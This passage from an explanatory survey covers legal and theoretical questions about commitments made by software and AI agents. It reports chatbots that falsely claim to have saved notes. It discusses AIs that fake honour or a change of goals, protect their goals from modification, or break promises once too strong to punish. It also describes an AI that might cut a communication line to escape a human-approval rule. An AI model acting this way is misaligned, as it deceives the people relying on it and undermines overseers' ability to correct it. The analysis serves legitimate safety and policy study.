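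The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed Quoine to cancel. Any human trader who saw these prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did the next morning. Mance thought a court could undo such a trade if the mistake was easy to correct, no third party had acquired rights and nobody had suffered from relying on it. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade through programs without keeping a right to review the results. A court that reviewed the price afterwards would give them a protection they had not bargained for.

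The two sides disagree about what someone accepts by automating a decision. Mance's view fits an imprecise mandate better, because people who leave the details to a program rarely mean to accept every result it could produce. But when software trades quickly, his conditions for cancelling a trade may soon stop being met. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, although nobody in the case argued that these sales prevented cancellation.

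Quoine lost on breach of contract, but the trial judge refused to order it to return the bitcoin to B2C2, because the price had risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2 was left with a claim for damages. The term had made the trades irrevocable in the sense that Quoine had no right to cancel them, but Quoine was still able to reverse them and became liable for doing so.

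The test for mistake also relied on both programs being deterministic, meaning that they always give the same output for the same input. A court can then ask why the programmer chose that output. An agent built on a language model may accept an offer that its developer and its user never considered, so a court can learn much less from their reasons for setting it up. UNCITRAL discussed a general rule for determining a user's state of mind in such cases but left the question to the courts.

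### When a chatbot promises something the company never offered

A company may also have to pay for something its software said, even if it wasn't in any contract. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction and was turned down.

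In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal in this case found negligent misrepresentation. It did not enforce a promise, though people often describe the case as one in which a chatbot's promise bound an airline. To establish negligent misrepresentation, a customer has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was careless in making the statement, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The tribunal thought it reasonable for the customer not to check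 one part of the website against another.

Here the damages were the difference between the two fares, about what the customer would have received if Air Canada had kept the chatbot's promise. But damages for misrepresentation can be worth much less than the promise itself. If a chatbot offered a free flight to someone who spent nothing because of the offer, she would get no damages, even though enforcing the promise would give her the flight. Air Canada also never submitted the contract terms it said protected it, so a company with better evidence might have won.

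Customer-service chatbots also make promises on behalf of other people, such as "a colleague will call you back today". Tang and colleagues studied these along with the reminder requests described earlier, and they distinguish three reasons why a chatbot may have no way to keep its promise:

- **Capability:** the chatbot has no tool for the task, as when it offers to email a summary but cannot send email.
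- **Temporal:** the task falls at a time when the chatbot will not be running.
- **Agentive:** someone else has to act, and the chatbot has no way to pass on the request.

Only the last of these concerns authority over someone else. Tang and colleagues ran each request with two kinds of system prompt, one for a general assistant and one for a support agent at a fictional utility company. Without tools, the four open-weight models failed in 30.6 percent of their replies as support agents, compared with 45.9 percent as general assistants. But 27.3 percent of the promises they made as support agents were agentive failures, compared with 1.3 percent as general assistants. These failures disappeared once the chatbot could open a ticket for human staff.

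Other tools helped less than one might expect. As general assistants, the models still failed in 14.8 percent of replies when they had a scheduler, 28.8 percent when they could save notes for later conversations and 23.7 percent when they could open tickets. Some failures involved things the available tool could not do, but in others the model had the right tool and did not use it. For example, models with the note-saving tool falsely claimed to have saved something in 10.4 percent of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol made no such false claims in 5,860 replies, though it was again grading itself.

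The simplest remedy, a short paragraph telling the model when it would run and what it could reach, cut failures to 25.0 percent in the set-up without tools but made no difference where the model had a scheduler. Detailed instructions about using the scheduler reduced failures there by only 4.4 percentage points, and models more often refused reminders they could have set. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones reduced failures by 12.5 points with few extra refusals. Rewriting doesn't set the reminder, but it removes the false promise, so the customer knows to look for help elsewhere.

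An operator can therefore find many empty promises before any customer sees one. In a claim like Moffatt's, this makes it harder for the company to argue that it took reasonable care. The customer would still have to show a loss, for example that she missed a payment deadline while waiting for the call.

### Writing down the agent's limits

Companies that deal with each other regularly can agree in advance on what happens when an agent acts unexpectedly. Article 8 of the Model Law offers a default rule, which countries may leave out when they enact the rest. Under this rule, a party cannot rely on an action by the other party's automated system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the party seeking to rely on it knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

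This rule is more generous to the user than the test in *Quoine*, because the user need not show unconscionable behaviour or a mistake about a contract term. However, it applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and a term making all trades final might count as such an agreement.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that proposes model rules, is working with UNCITRAL on contract terms for businesses and has a working draft that it has not yet adopted. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) gives businesses three definitions of an "unexpected outcome" to choose from. Under the first, an action is unexpected if it falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract; under the second, if the parties could not reasonably have expected it; and under the third,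 if it deviates from the limits or objectives that the user set.

The choice of definition matters most when the mandate is vague. If the company had told its purchasing agent to spend no more than $2,000, a three-year contract worth $30,000 would be unexpected under the third definition. If the company had asked only for "a sensible price", it would have to argue that the contract was not sensible. The definition based on reasonable expectations would serve it better, although the outcome would be harder to predict. The draft also requires each party to set its system's limits to match the contract, which gives companies a reason to decide on those limits beforehand.

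Payment systems have begun to record limits in a form that sellers can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy. A user who is present signs for the exact items and price. For purchases the agent will make later on its own, the user signs instructions in advance, which can include a maximum price. A seller who receives a mandate with a limit of $200 can hardly claim to have believed the agent could spend $500. But the signature proves only that the user approved the wording. If the user signed an instruction to buy at "a sensible price", the seller and the user can still disagree about what it allows.

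### Treaties

States face the same problem when a diplomat agrees to something her government did not want. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives them few grounds for escaping the agreement. Under article 47, a state that specifically restricted its representative's authority cannot escape a treaty because she exceeded it, unless it told the other states about the restriction before she gave its consent. This is close to apparent authority, since secret instructions do not count against a state that did not know about them. An imprecise mandate is worse for the government than a secret limit, because it may contain no specific restriction that the government could have disclosed.

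Under Article 48, a state may withdraw its consent to a treaty if it was wrong about a fact or situation that formed an essential basis for agreeing. It may not do so if its own conduct contributed to the error or if it had reason to notice it. A bad bargain made with accurate information does not count as an error.

Article 56 applies to treaties that have no terms on ending or leaving them. A state can leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. Lawyers usually cite peace treaties and border treaties as ones whose nature implies no such right.

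Governments have a safeguard that the company buying monitor arms lacked. Many treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them, meaning that it gives final consent after its negotiators have signed. Ministers or legislators can therefore reject a signed text without breaking a commitment. A government loses this safeguard if it agrees to be bound by signature alone.

### An AI delegate that gives up a gas field

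Imagine a government that instructs an AI delegate to "secure a lasting peace" with a neighbouring country and tells the neighbour it will accept whatever the delegate agrees to. The delegate gives the neighbour a gas field permanently, and in return the neighbour withdraws its troops from the border. The government is horrified and wants the field back.

The delegate probably lacked actual authority. Peace agreements often involve concessions, so the mandate must have allowed some. But a reasonable human negotiator would probably have asked before permanently giving up a valuable resource, especially if a 20-year lease might have been enough. The government's announcement still gave the delegate apparent authority, unless the neighbour had reason to doubt that authority. If human negotiators had refused to give up this field for years, the neighbour should perhaps have checked that the AI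 delegate was authorised to do so.

Treaties follow different rules from those for private agents. The Vienna Convention is written for representatives who are people, so the neighbour might first have to show that software can give a state's consent at all. Under article 8, a treaty concluded by an unauthorized representative has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The table shows how other facts would affect the case if the government's announcement were enough to overcome this problem.

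| Fact | Can the government withdraw? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement, it told the neighbour that the delegate could not give up natural resources. | Yes, under article 47. | The neighbour, which has withdrawn its troops and loses the field. |
| It gave this limit only to the delegate. | No. | The government. |
| The delegate relied on a survey that wrongly showed the field to be almost empty. | Possibly, under article 48, but not if the government's own carelessness led to the error. | The neighbour if the error counts, otherwise the government. |
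| The delegate knew the field's value and thought peace was worth it. | No. | The government. |
| The treaty says nothing about leaving. | Probably not under article 56, since this is a peace treaty and the transfer is permanent. | The government. |
| The government learned of a valid ground for withdrawal but continued to accept the benefits of the treaty. | Probably not, because article 45 treats such conduct as acceptance. | The government. |

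The commercial rules do not apply to treaties, but they would give similar answers. The government would fail the test in *Quoine* because it was mistaken about its delegate's judgment, not about a term of the deal. Article 8 of the Model Law would help the government only if the neighbour should have realized that it did not expect such a concession. A definition of "unexpected" based on the user's instructions would help very little, because the delegate did what it was told and secured peace.

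Suppose the agreement takes effect through a smart contract that transfers the field's ownership record and all its future income to the neighbour as soon as the delegate signs. Neither government can stop or change the program, and no court has power over the neighbour. None of this makes a defective treaty valid, so the answers in the middle column stay the same. But the government, which could have kept the field while the two sides argued if the transfer had not yet happened, now has to persuade the neighbour to give it back.

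In *Quoine*, the exchange controlled its customers' accounts, so it could reverse the trades first and defend itself later. The government is in the opposite position. Suppose the field is worth 100 and the government has a 60 percent chance of showing that it may withdraw. If it still holds the field and would comply with a ruling against it, its expected loss is 40. If the neighbour already has the field and would obey only half of the rulings against it, the government gets the field back 30 percent of the time and its expected loss is 70.

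The government cannot revoke the transfer, but the transfer is not necessarily irreversible, because the neighbour may still choose to return the field. Reversing it becomes harder as the neighbour burns the gas or sells the income to a buyer who did not know about the dispute.

The government could protect itself by requiring a minister's signature or by delaying the transfer for 90 days. Either would let someone read the agreement before it took effect. The neighbour would probably keep its troops on the border until then.

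## Promises by an agent that can rewrite itself

In the gas field example, the government cannot stop the transfer because the smart contract runs outside its control. By contrast, an AI agent that controls its own code can delete any rule it has written there, or build a successor that never had the rule. Self-modification means an agent changing its own code, weights, goals or decision procedure. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, counts a change to an agent's values or decision theory as a commitment. But an agent that can make such a change can often reverse it.

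### What "cannot revise" means for such an agent

Suppose a robot's only goal is to play as much chess as possible, and it plays 10 games a day. Its owner offers it a faster processor, which would let it play 20, if it promises to leave the board free on Sundays. With the processor, it would play 120 games a week if it kept the promise and 140 if it broke it, compared with 70 if it turned the offer down. Whether the robot can revise its promise depends on three things:

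- **Could it play on Sundays again?** It couldn't if the owner locked the board away. But if the only obstacle is a line in its own code, it could delete the line or build a second robot without it.
- **Would it want to?** With chess as its only goal, it would, because it would gain 20 games a week. It wouldn't if it had come to care more about keeping the promise than about those games.
- **Does anyone else have the power to make it change?** The owner can release the robot from its promise, which gives it permission to play. Only someone who can reprogram it can force it to change, and if it has full control of its software, nobody can.

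An agent with full control of its software can nearly always go back on a promise. It might store the promise on a chip it cannot rewrite, but it could then move to another chip. Unless something outside the agent prevents this, the promise lasts only until the agent or a successor wants to drop it.

That could still be a very long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that powerful people might keep a society the same indefinitely because they never change their minds, even though they could. The owner of the chess robot would likewise be satisfied if the robot could change its mind but never did. To rely on that, though, she would have to predict how every later version of the robot would behave, including versions much more intelligent than she is.

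### Why an agent might protect its goals

An agent deciding whether to change its goals has to judge the likely results by its current goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that this will lead almost all systems to protect their goals from modification. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later summary of the argument, gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

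This argument should reassure a creditor only if keeping the promise is one of the agent's goals. The chess robot made its promise as a means to more chess. Once it has the processor, keeping the promise only reduces how much chess it can play, so it can drop the promise without changing its goals. Because it protects its current goals, it will even resist if its owner tries to make it care about Sundays. If it already cared about keeping its promise, it would resist attempts to remove that goal and would try to pass it on to its successors.

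An agent may have reason to adopt a new goal. Self-Aware Systems lists a few unusual cases, such as a very poor system that accepts payment to start promoting a marketer's products, or a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. The owner's offer could be another case. If she would give the processor only to a robot that had really come to care about its promise, the robot would get 120 games a week by changing and 70 by refusing. But if she can't tell whether it has changed, it does better by falsely claiming that it has, which gets it 140.

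The exact goal the robot adopts also matters. If the goal is never to play on Sundays, the robot will refuse even if the owner later wants a Sunday game, and releasing it from the promise would have no effect. A goal of keeping promises until the person who received them cancels them would leave the decision with her.

The argument works best for an agent with clear goals, which a trained AI system may not have. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A vague inclination to keep promises might get little or no weight in that function, which the system would then protect from change.

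### Fixing beliefs and preferences on purpose

An agent could also use self-modification to make itself harder to change. MacAskill expects people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. This is easiest to imagine for digital people, whose beliefs and preferences would be stored in code or neural weights, but he thinks advances in neuroscience might make it possible for biological people too.

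MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes herself so certain of her religion that no evidence could rationally change her mind. A political extremist might give himself an irrevocable preference for his party to prove his loyalty. MacAskill also worries that communities might press members who are not extremists to adopt an unshakeable disgust for views the community finds unacceptable.

The zealot and the extremist would be stuck in different ways. No evidence could convince the zealot that she had made a mistake. The extremist might notice that his party had become corrupt and still prefer it. The technology that fixed his preference could perhaps remove it, but he wouldn't want that, because it would mean abandoning the party.

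A preference can also give its holder a reason not to change it. MacAskill gives the example of someone who chooses a two-part preference, to obey a favoured religious teacher and to go on wanting to obey. The second part gives the follower a reason to refuse any change to the first. Even an order from the teacher to stop obeying might not release him, because the two parts would then conflict and it is unclear which would prevail.

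Parfit's young Russian relied on his wife to hold him to his plan to give away his land. If he had been able to rewrite himself, he could have made his socialist ideals permanent instead. His older self would not have objected to losing the land, but this wouldn't show that the young man had chosen well, because he would have removed his older self's ability to disagree.

### The case against relying on an AI's promise

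Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider a much larger bargain in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They imagine an AI that humans can still shut down but that could grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Humans offer to let it grow if it promises to spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans should refuse because the AI would not keep its word, and they give two reasons for expecting it to break its promise.

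Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the AI would value keeping promises for its own sake. People benefit from a reputation for honesty, but the benefits often come much later. On the usual account, evolution could not easily produce people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake, so people evolved a general dislike of cheating instead. Developers train AI systems with gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a system's weights, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why this should produce the same shortcut. Even if developers trained an AI to keep deals, the two expect it would end up with a strange version of that preference, much as people evolved to like foods that helped them survive and now eat ice cream.

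Human honour is also unreliable when one side is much stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares point to European colonists who broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, though they add that some colonists mostly kept their agreements.

The AI would also have no practical reason to keep its promise, because humans could not punish it once it became a superintelligence. It would be like a borrower who already has the money and lives in a town without courts.

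They don't think it would help if the AI could bind itself. Suppose a reckless developer is two months away from building a rival AI that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. The first AI then has a strong reason to offer humans an honest deal. But an AI that was lying, or was wrong about how it would think later, would make the same promise. The AI could offer humans tools for checking its mind, but they couldn't tell whether the tools worked. *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, a shorter page on the same website, says humanity treats "betrayers and dealkeepers alike", so the AI gains nothing by being a dealkeeper and has the same reason to pretend as the chess robot did.

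Yudkowsky and Soares think that weaker AIs may keep some deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they regard a weaker AI as a different person from the superintelligence it becomes, and doubt that promises made by one can bind the other. They cautiously compare this to the way most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four.

This last argument seems to conflict with Omohundro's. If agents protect their goals, a weak AI that really wanted to keep its promise would try to make its stronger successor want to keep it too, whereas a four-year-old has no such control over the adult she becomes. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the honourable behaviour is a "mask" that training has put over the system, and that it will fail as the system becomes much more capable. The disagreement is therefore about whether a promise-keeping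 AI has honour as a lasting goal or only behaves honourably for now.

### Buying a used car

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The seller knows whether the car works, but the buyer doesn't. If *p* is the probability that it works, the buyer's expected gain is

10,000*p* − 8,000,

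which is positive only when *p* is above 80 percent.

The share of honest sellers in town may not be a good estimate of *p*. Suppose half the sellers always sell working cars, and the other half sell working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. A mechanic can buy from anybody and gain $2,000. An ordinary buyer has a 50 percent chance of getting a working car, so she expects to lose $3,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think real AIs would probably behave like the second group of sellers, keeping deals only with those who can tell dealkeepers from dealbreakers. Humans can't tell them apart, so they would be in the same position as the ordinary buyers.

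The 80 percent figure assumes that the buyer loses nothing by walking away. If being without a working car costs her another $5,000, she does better to buy whenever *p* is above about 53 percent. Humans facing the reckless developer are in a similar position, since refusing the deal could also end in disaster. But the buyer's need for a car does not make this one more likely to work. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that desperate people may spend their effort persuading themselves to take the deal when they should be learning to inspect cars.

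Inspection could work between AIs that can read each other's code. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They think two superintelligences could make deals on this principle, but that humans could not take part because humans cannot work out what an AI will do once it becomes superintelligent.

### Looking for an honourable AI

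*Honorable AI*, a post by Kaarel, proposes that humans examine an AI before it becomes more intelligent than they are. They would look for one that is about as capable as a human, could quickly become powerful enough to take over the world, and would keep its promises even in extreme situations.

They would then ask it to promise to destroy all attempts to build human-level AI for 1,000 years while disturbing human life as little as possible. After that, it would divide the universe roughly in half and leave with its kind for one of the halves. If it agreed, humans would give it access to the outside world and stop trying to restrict it.

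Dishonourable AIs would also accept the offer, as Kaarel acknowledges, so humans would have to filter them out before making it. The promise is meant to give an honourable AI a reason to help, since most honourable AIs would do far less for humans if they had never promised to.

Kaarel argues that an AI would keep this promise if it never lies and can turn itself into an agent that will do a particular thing. Because it never lies, it can say yes only if it will do what humans ask. It prefers half the universe to nothing, so it makes itself into an AI that will carry out the task and then truthfully says yes. The chess robot differs because it could claim to have changed without doing so.

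#### Whether honour would survive growth

The AI would then have to stay honourable as it grew. Kaarel thinks this is much easier than building a new kind of mind that is good to humans, because the AI would be preserving something it already cares about. It could test changes on copies of itself before adopting them. It might not need to change much either. Kaarel guesses that a very capable human who ran 100 times faster and could make copies of himself might get AI banned within about a year. The promise could therefore limit the AI's self-improvement until the task is finished.

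But the AI might have to keep its word for what would feel to it like more than a million years, to a species it has no natural ties with. Kaarel suspects that most people who are normally very honourable would fail in such a strange situation. Kaarel doesn't claim to be an exception and would tell aliens who made the same offer that someone else might be a better choice.

The commenter TsviBT doubts that honour of this kind is natural for very intelligent agents, because they would gain more by being honest only with those who can detect lies. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to behave this way. TsviBT also thinks breaking such a promise can be right. For example, a human who promised part of the universe to aliens who eat their own babies, and later became wiser, should perhaps break that promise.

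Kaarel replies that the plan only needs the AI to keep its old promise. A more intelligent AI might do that even if it stopped being honest in new dealings with minds at its own level that can't read it well. An agent may also want others to make it offers even when they can't read its mind, which gives it a reason to announce that it will treat them honourably. If it doesn't lie, the announcement has to be true. TsviBT's objection is harder to answer when the AI comes to believe that the promise was wrong, because greater intelligence may give it good reasons to think so.

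#### Whether humans could find one

Kaarel imagines simulating worlds in which AIs evolve without knowing about humans, and then reading what they write about promises. One useful topic would be Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment about a man stranded in a desert. A driver who is good at reading people will rescue him only if he will pay once they reach town, when he no longer needs the driver. Humans would look for an AI that had thought carefully about such cases, concluded that it should pay, and had a good record of keeping promises.

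Kaarel guesses that at least one in ten billion human-level creatures produced by evolution would be honourable enough. Kaarel thinks this is still far more than the share that would happen to have human values. One commenter puts the figure between one in a thousand and one in ten million.

Honourable AIs would be so rare that the test would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose one candidate in a million is honourable, and the test accepts every honourable candidate but also one in 10,000 of the others. About 100 dishonourable AIs would then pass for each honourable one, so an AI that passes would have only about a 1 percent chance of being honourable. To reach the car buyer's 80 percent, the test would have to accept no more than one in four million of the dishonourable candidates.

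Another commenter doubts that essays are good evidence, because people often write about how they would like to behave. He is more hopeful about AIs than people, since researchers can put copies of an AI through thousands of trials without any copy remembering the other trials. But an AI that suspects someone is looking for honourable systems has a reason to fake honour. Kaarel would prefer to discard worlds where this happens. That would be hard with systems trained on human writing, which describes people and includes proposals like this one.

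Kaarel also warns against making several AIs and choosing whichever promises humans the most. A dishonourable AI doesn't intend to keep its promises, so it can promise more than any honest one.

#### What to ask for

Kaarel thinks any precise version of the promise would be badly flawed, while an imprecise one would leave the AI to decide what it means. "Disturb human life as little as possible" is vague, and no court could rule on the AI's interpretation. In the discussion below *Honorable AI*, Kaarel argues against just asking the AI to "be nice to us", because it might then shape human life forever. A promise to ban AI and otherwise stay away leaves people freer to develop in their own way.

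Kaarel does not recommend starting such a project now. The post does not describe a version that anyone could finish before someone else built a human-level AI, and Kaarel thinks it would be better for humans to ban such systems themselves.

### Paying humans in advance

Everything so far assumes that humans must give the AI something first and then hope it keeps its promise. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) reverses the order. In the model, the superintelligence cares nothing for human welfare, is too strong to punish and deals with humans only once. It wants zinc, which humans produce.

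Humans move first. If they produce a large amount of zinc, the superintelligence steals it. So they produce only enough for themselves and offer to make more if it pays in advance. Thompson uses the following payoffs for the superintelligence:

- *S* for stealing a large stock of zinc
- *E* for buying zinc
- *I* for ignoring humans and using its resources elsewhere
- *s* for stealing the little that humans have when they produce only for themselves

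He assumes that *S* > *E* > *I* > *s*. The zinc arrives later if the superintelligence pays in advance, so it values the purchase at *βE*, where *β* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures its patience. Stealing gets it only *s*, which is less than *I*, so its real choice is between buying and ignoring humans. It buys if *βE* ≥ *I*, or

*β* ≥ *I*/*E*.

If buying is worth 50 and ignoring humans is worth 30, it pays in advance whenever *β* is at least 0.6.

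The superintelligence promises nothing in this trade, so humans don't need to know whether it is honourable. It has to trust them, and Thompson argues that they will deliver because the superintelligence would otherwise take what little they have. But in the model, humans receive the same income from the sale whether or not they do the work. If producing the zinc takes more effort than their few possessions are worth, they would do better to keep the payment and deliver nothing, and a superintelligence that foresaw this would not pay.

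The trade also depends on *E* being larger than *I*. If the superintelligence could build machines that made ignoring humans worth 55, *I*/*E* would be 1.1, and it would not buy, however patient it was. Thompson argues that a superintelligence might leave making zinc to humans even if it were better at it, because it would have more valuable things to do. This argument is less convincing if the superintelligence can cheaply build simple machines for the job.

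The model also treats humanity as a single player. Real producers would have to refuse together, and the superintelligence could try to bribe or threaten some of them. Even if it ignored humans, it might want the land they live on. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to limit the damage, but only if they had something it wanted.

In another version of the model, a superintelligence rules humans for many periods and might choose to limit its own power. If it can take anything, people have little reason to produce more than they need. Suppose they produce 100 units and it takes half, or 50. If it promised to take no more than 40 percent, they might produce 150 units, and it could take 60.

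Once people have produced the 150 units, however, the superintelligence could take them all. Suppose this left it with only 20 units in every later period, because people would stop producing more. It would keep to its limit only if it valued a unit in the next period at least 69 percent as much as a unit now. Thompson expects a system that could live indefinitely to be this patient. But the promise would last only while the superintelligence wanted what humans produced, so it would not be irrevocable.

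### What remains untested

No superintelligence exists yet, so researchers cannot observe how one would treat an old promise. Experiments on current AI systems could test parts of these arguments, but the results might not apply to much more capable systems.

| Premise | Who relies on it | A possible experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An AI keeps its goals as it becomes more capable. | Omohundro, for most advanced systems; *Honorable AI*, for the goal of keeping a promise | Train a model to keep costly promises, improve its other abilities, and test it again. |
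| Training will not produce lasting, human-like honour. | Yudkowsky and Soares | See whether models keep costly promises when they believe nobody will find out. |
| People can tell an honourable AI from one that is pretending. | *Honorable AI* | Train some models to fake honour and ask investigators to identify them. |
| A superintelligence would want what humans produce. | Thompson | None that would settle the matter beforehand. |

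The workplace study by Wei and colleagues doesn't settle any of these questions, because its assistants had nothing to gain by dropping a promise.

### When the only person who can approve a change is gone

Developers may prefer a system that does not decide for itself which of its goals to keep. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. The developers want to stop the AI from drifting away from what they want, and people can still approve a change if its values turn out to be wrong. In this scenario, a war between AIs then wipes out humanity, so nobody is left to approve a change to the AI's values.

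The AI might still need to change its values. A rival could threaten to destroy something the AI values unless the AI gives in. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an AI could prepare for such threats by adopting a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives rivals something less harmful to threaten. For example, the AI might start to care about keeping a worthless file and become as likely to give in to a threat against the file as to the original threat. A rival could then threaten the file instead, and little would be lost if the rival carried out the threat. But the rule forbids adopting a surrogate goal, because doing so changes the AI's values.

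The AI may be technically able to rewrite itself, but it won't choose to if obeying the rule is one of its goals. Nobody is left to release it from the rule either, so it is in the same position as someone who made a promise to a friend who has since died. The developers never meant the rule to be irrevocable, but it became so when the last person who could approve a change died.

The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes an exception that would let the AI adopt a surrogate goal if it had no way to consult humans. The Center expects this to add very little risk of the AI acting against human wishes, since the exception would not allow any other change of values. But the AI would have to judge for itself whether humans were out of reach and whether the new goal was a surrogate. An AI trying to escape the rule might treat a broken communication line as proof that everyone was dead, or cut the line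 deliberately. The developers could require a year without contact before the exception applied, but a rival might carry out a threat within days.

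## Verifiable commitments and the race to commit first

Two AI systems might be able to check each other's commitments, even if humans can't tell whether an AI will keep its promise. They could then make deals that neither would risk on trust alone. But each might also try to commit first, and both could end up bound to incompatible demands.

### How a machine could prove its commitment

An AI could show the other party the program that will make the decision. If a lender could read a software agent's code and see that it always repays its loans, he wouldn't need to judge its character. He would still have to understand the code and know that the agent would actually run it.

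An AI could also hand the decision to a simpler successor. DiGiovanni (2026) gives the example of a subagent bound to instructions that others can audit, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's plan for research on bargaining between AIs. A small program with one task is easier to check than the AI that built it. But the audit proves very little unless the subagent also controls whatever is at stake, because the AI could otherwise overrule the subagent or empty the account before the subagent pays out.

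Special hardware can show that nobody has swapped the code after the inspection. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that keeps out even the machine's operating system. It can prove to outsiders what it is running, which engineers call remote attestation:

1. The owner loads a program into the sealed area.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters the program.
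3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that only genuine chips hold.
4. The other party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it inspected.

Running language models in protected hardware environments is already practical. *Conditional Recall* cites measurements on Nvidia's Hopper processors in which the protection slowed models by at most 7 percent. It also lists attacks in which researchers extracted secrets from such environments, for example by watching the timing of memory use.

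Attestation shows which program is running, but not what it will do. Anyone with some training can work out what a short payment program will do. For a language model with billions of weights, attestation only lets the other party confirm that the model is the same one they tested earlier.

### Program equilibrium

Game theorists have studied an idealized case in which each player can read the other's entire program. They usually start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

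Now suppose the players submit programs that read each other and then choose for them. One such program compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they are not. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of solution a program equilibrium in 2004, although other researchers had already found the same program.

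The players commit themselves when they submit their programs, because neither can intervene afterwards. Each program can therefore rely on what it reads in the other.

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two programmers who both wanted to cooperate would fail if one of them had added a blank line. A more flexible program might run the opponent's code to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another simulation, and neither program ever reaches a decision.

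*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every simulation above it copies that choice. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

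### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, instead of running a simulation. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When FairBot plays against another FairBot, both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev showed this using Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The outcome is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it might seem that both would fail to find a proof and defect.

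Löb's theorem applies to formal proof systems that can handle ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that conditional for every statement, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths.

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". The argument then runs as follows:

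1. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it, because that is the proof it searches for.
2. Once FairBot finds the proof, it cooperates, so P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from FairBot's code, so the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
5. Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, then P is true." Suppose L has a proof. The system can then also prove that L has a proof, and together these give a proof of P. By assumption, P is true if it has a proof. So if L has a proof, P is true. This is the sentence L, so the system has proved L. Since L has a proof, P follows.

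With Löb's theorem, therefore, neither program has to go first, because a finite proof settles both decisions at once. The programs don't have to be copies either, since Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, as do some that use different proof systems.

Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers FairBots that check only proofs up to a fixed length. Two such FairBots defect if the limit is too low to complete any proof, but a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches implies that both cooperate once the limit is high enough.

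FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues prefer a program they call PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows what each program does against four opponents.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
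|---|---|---|---|---|
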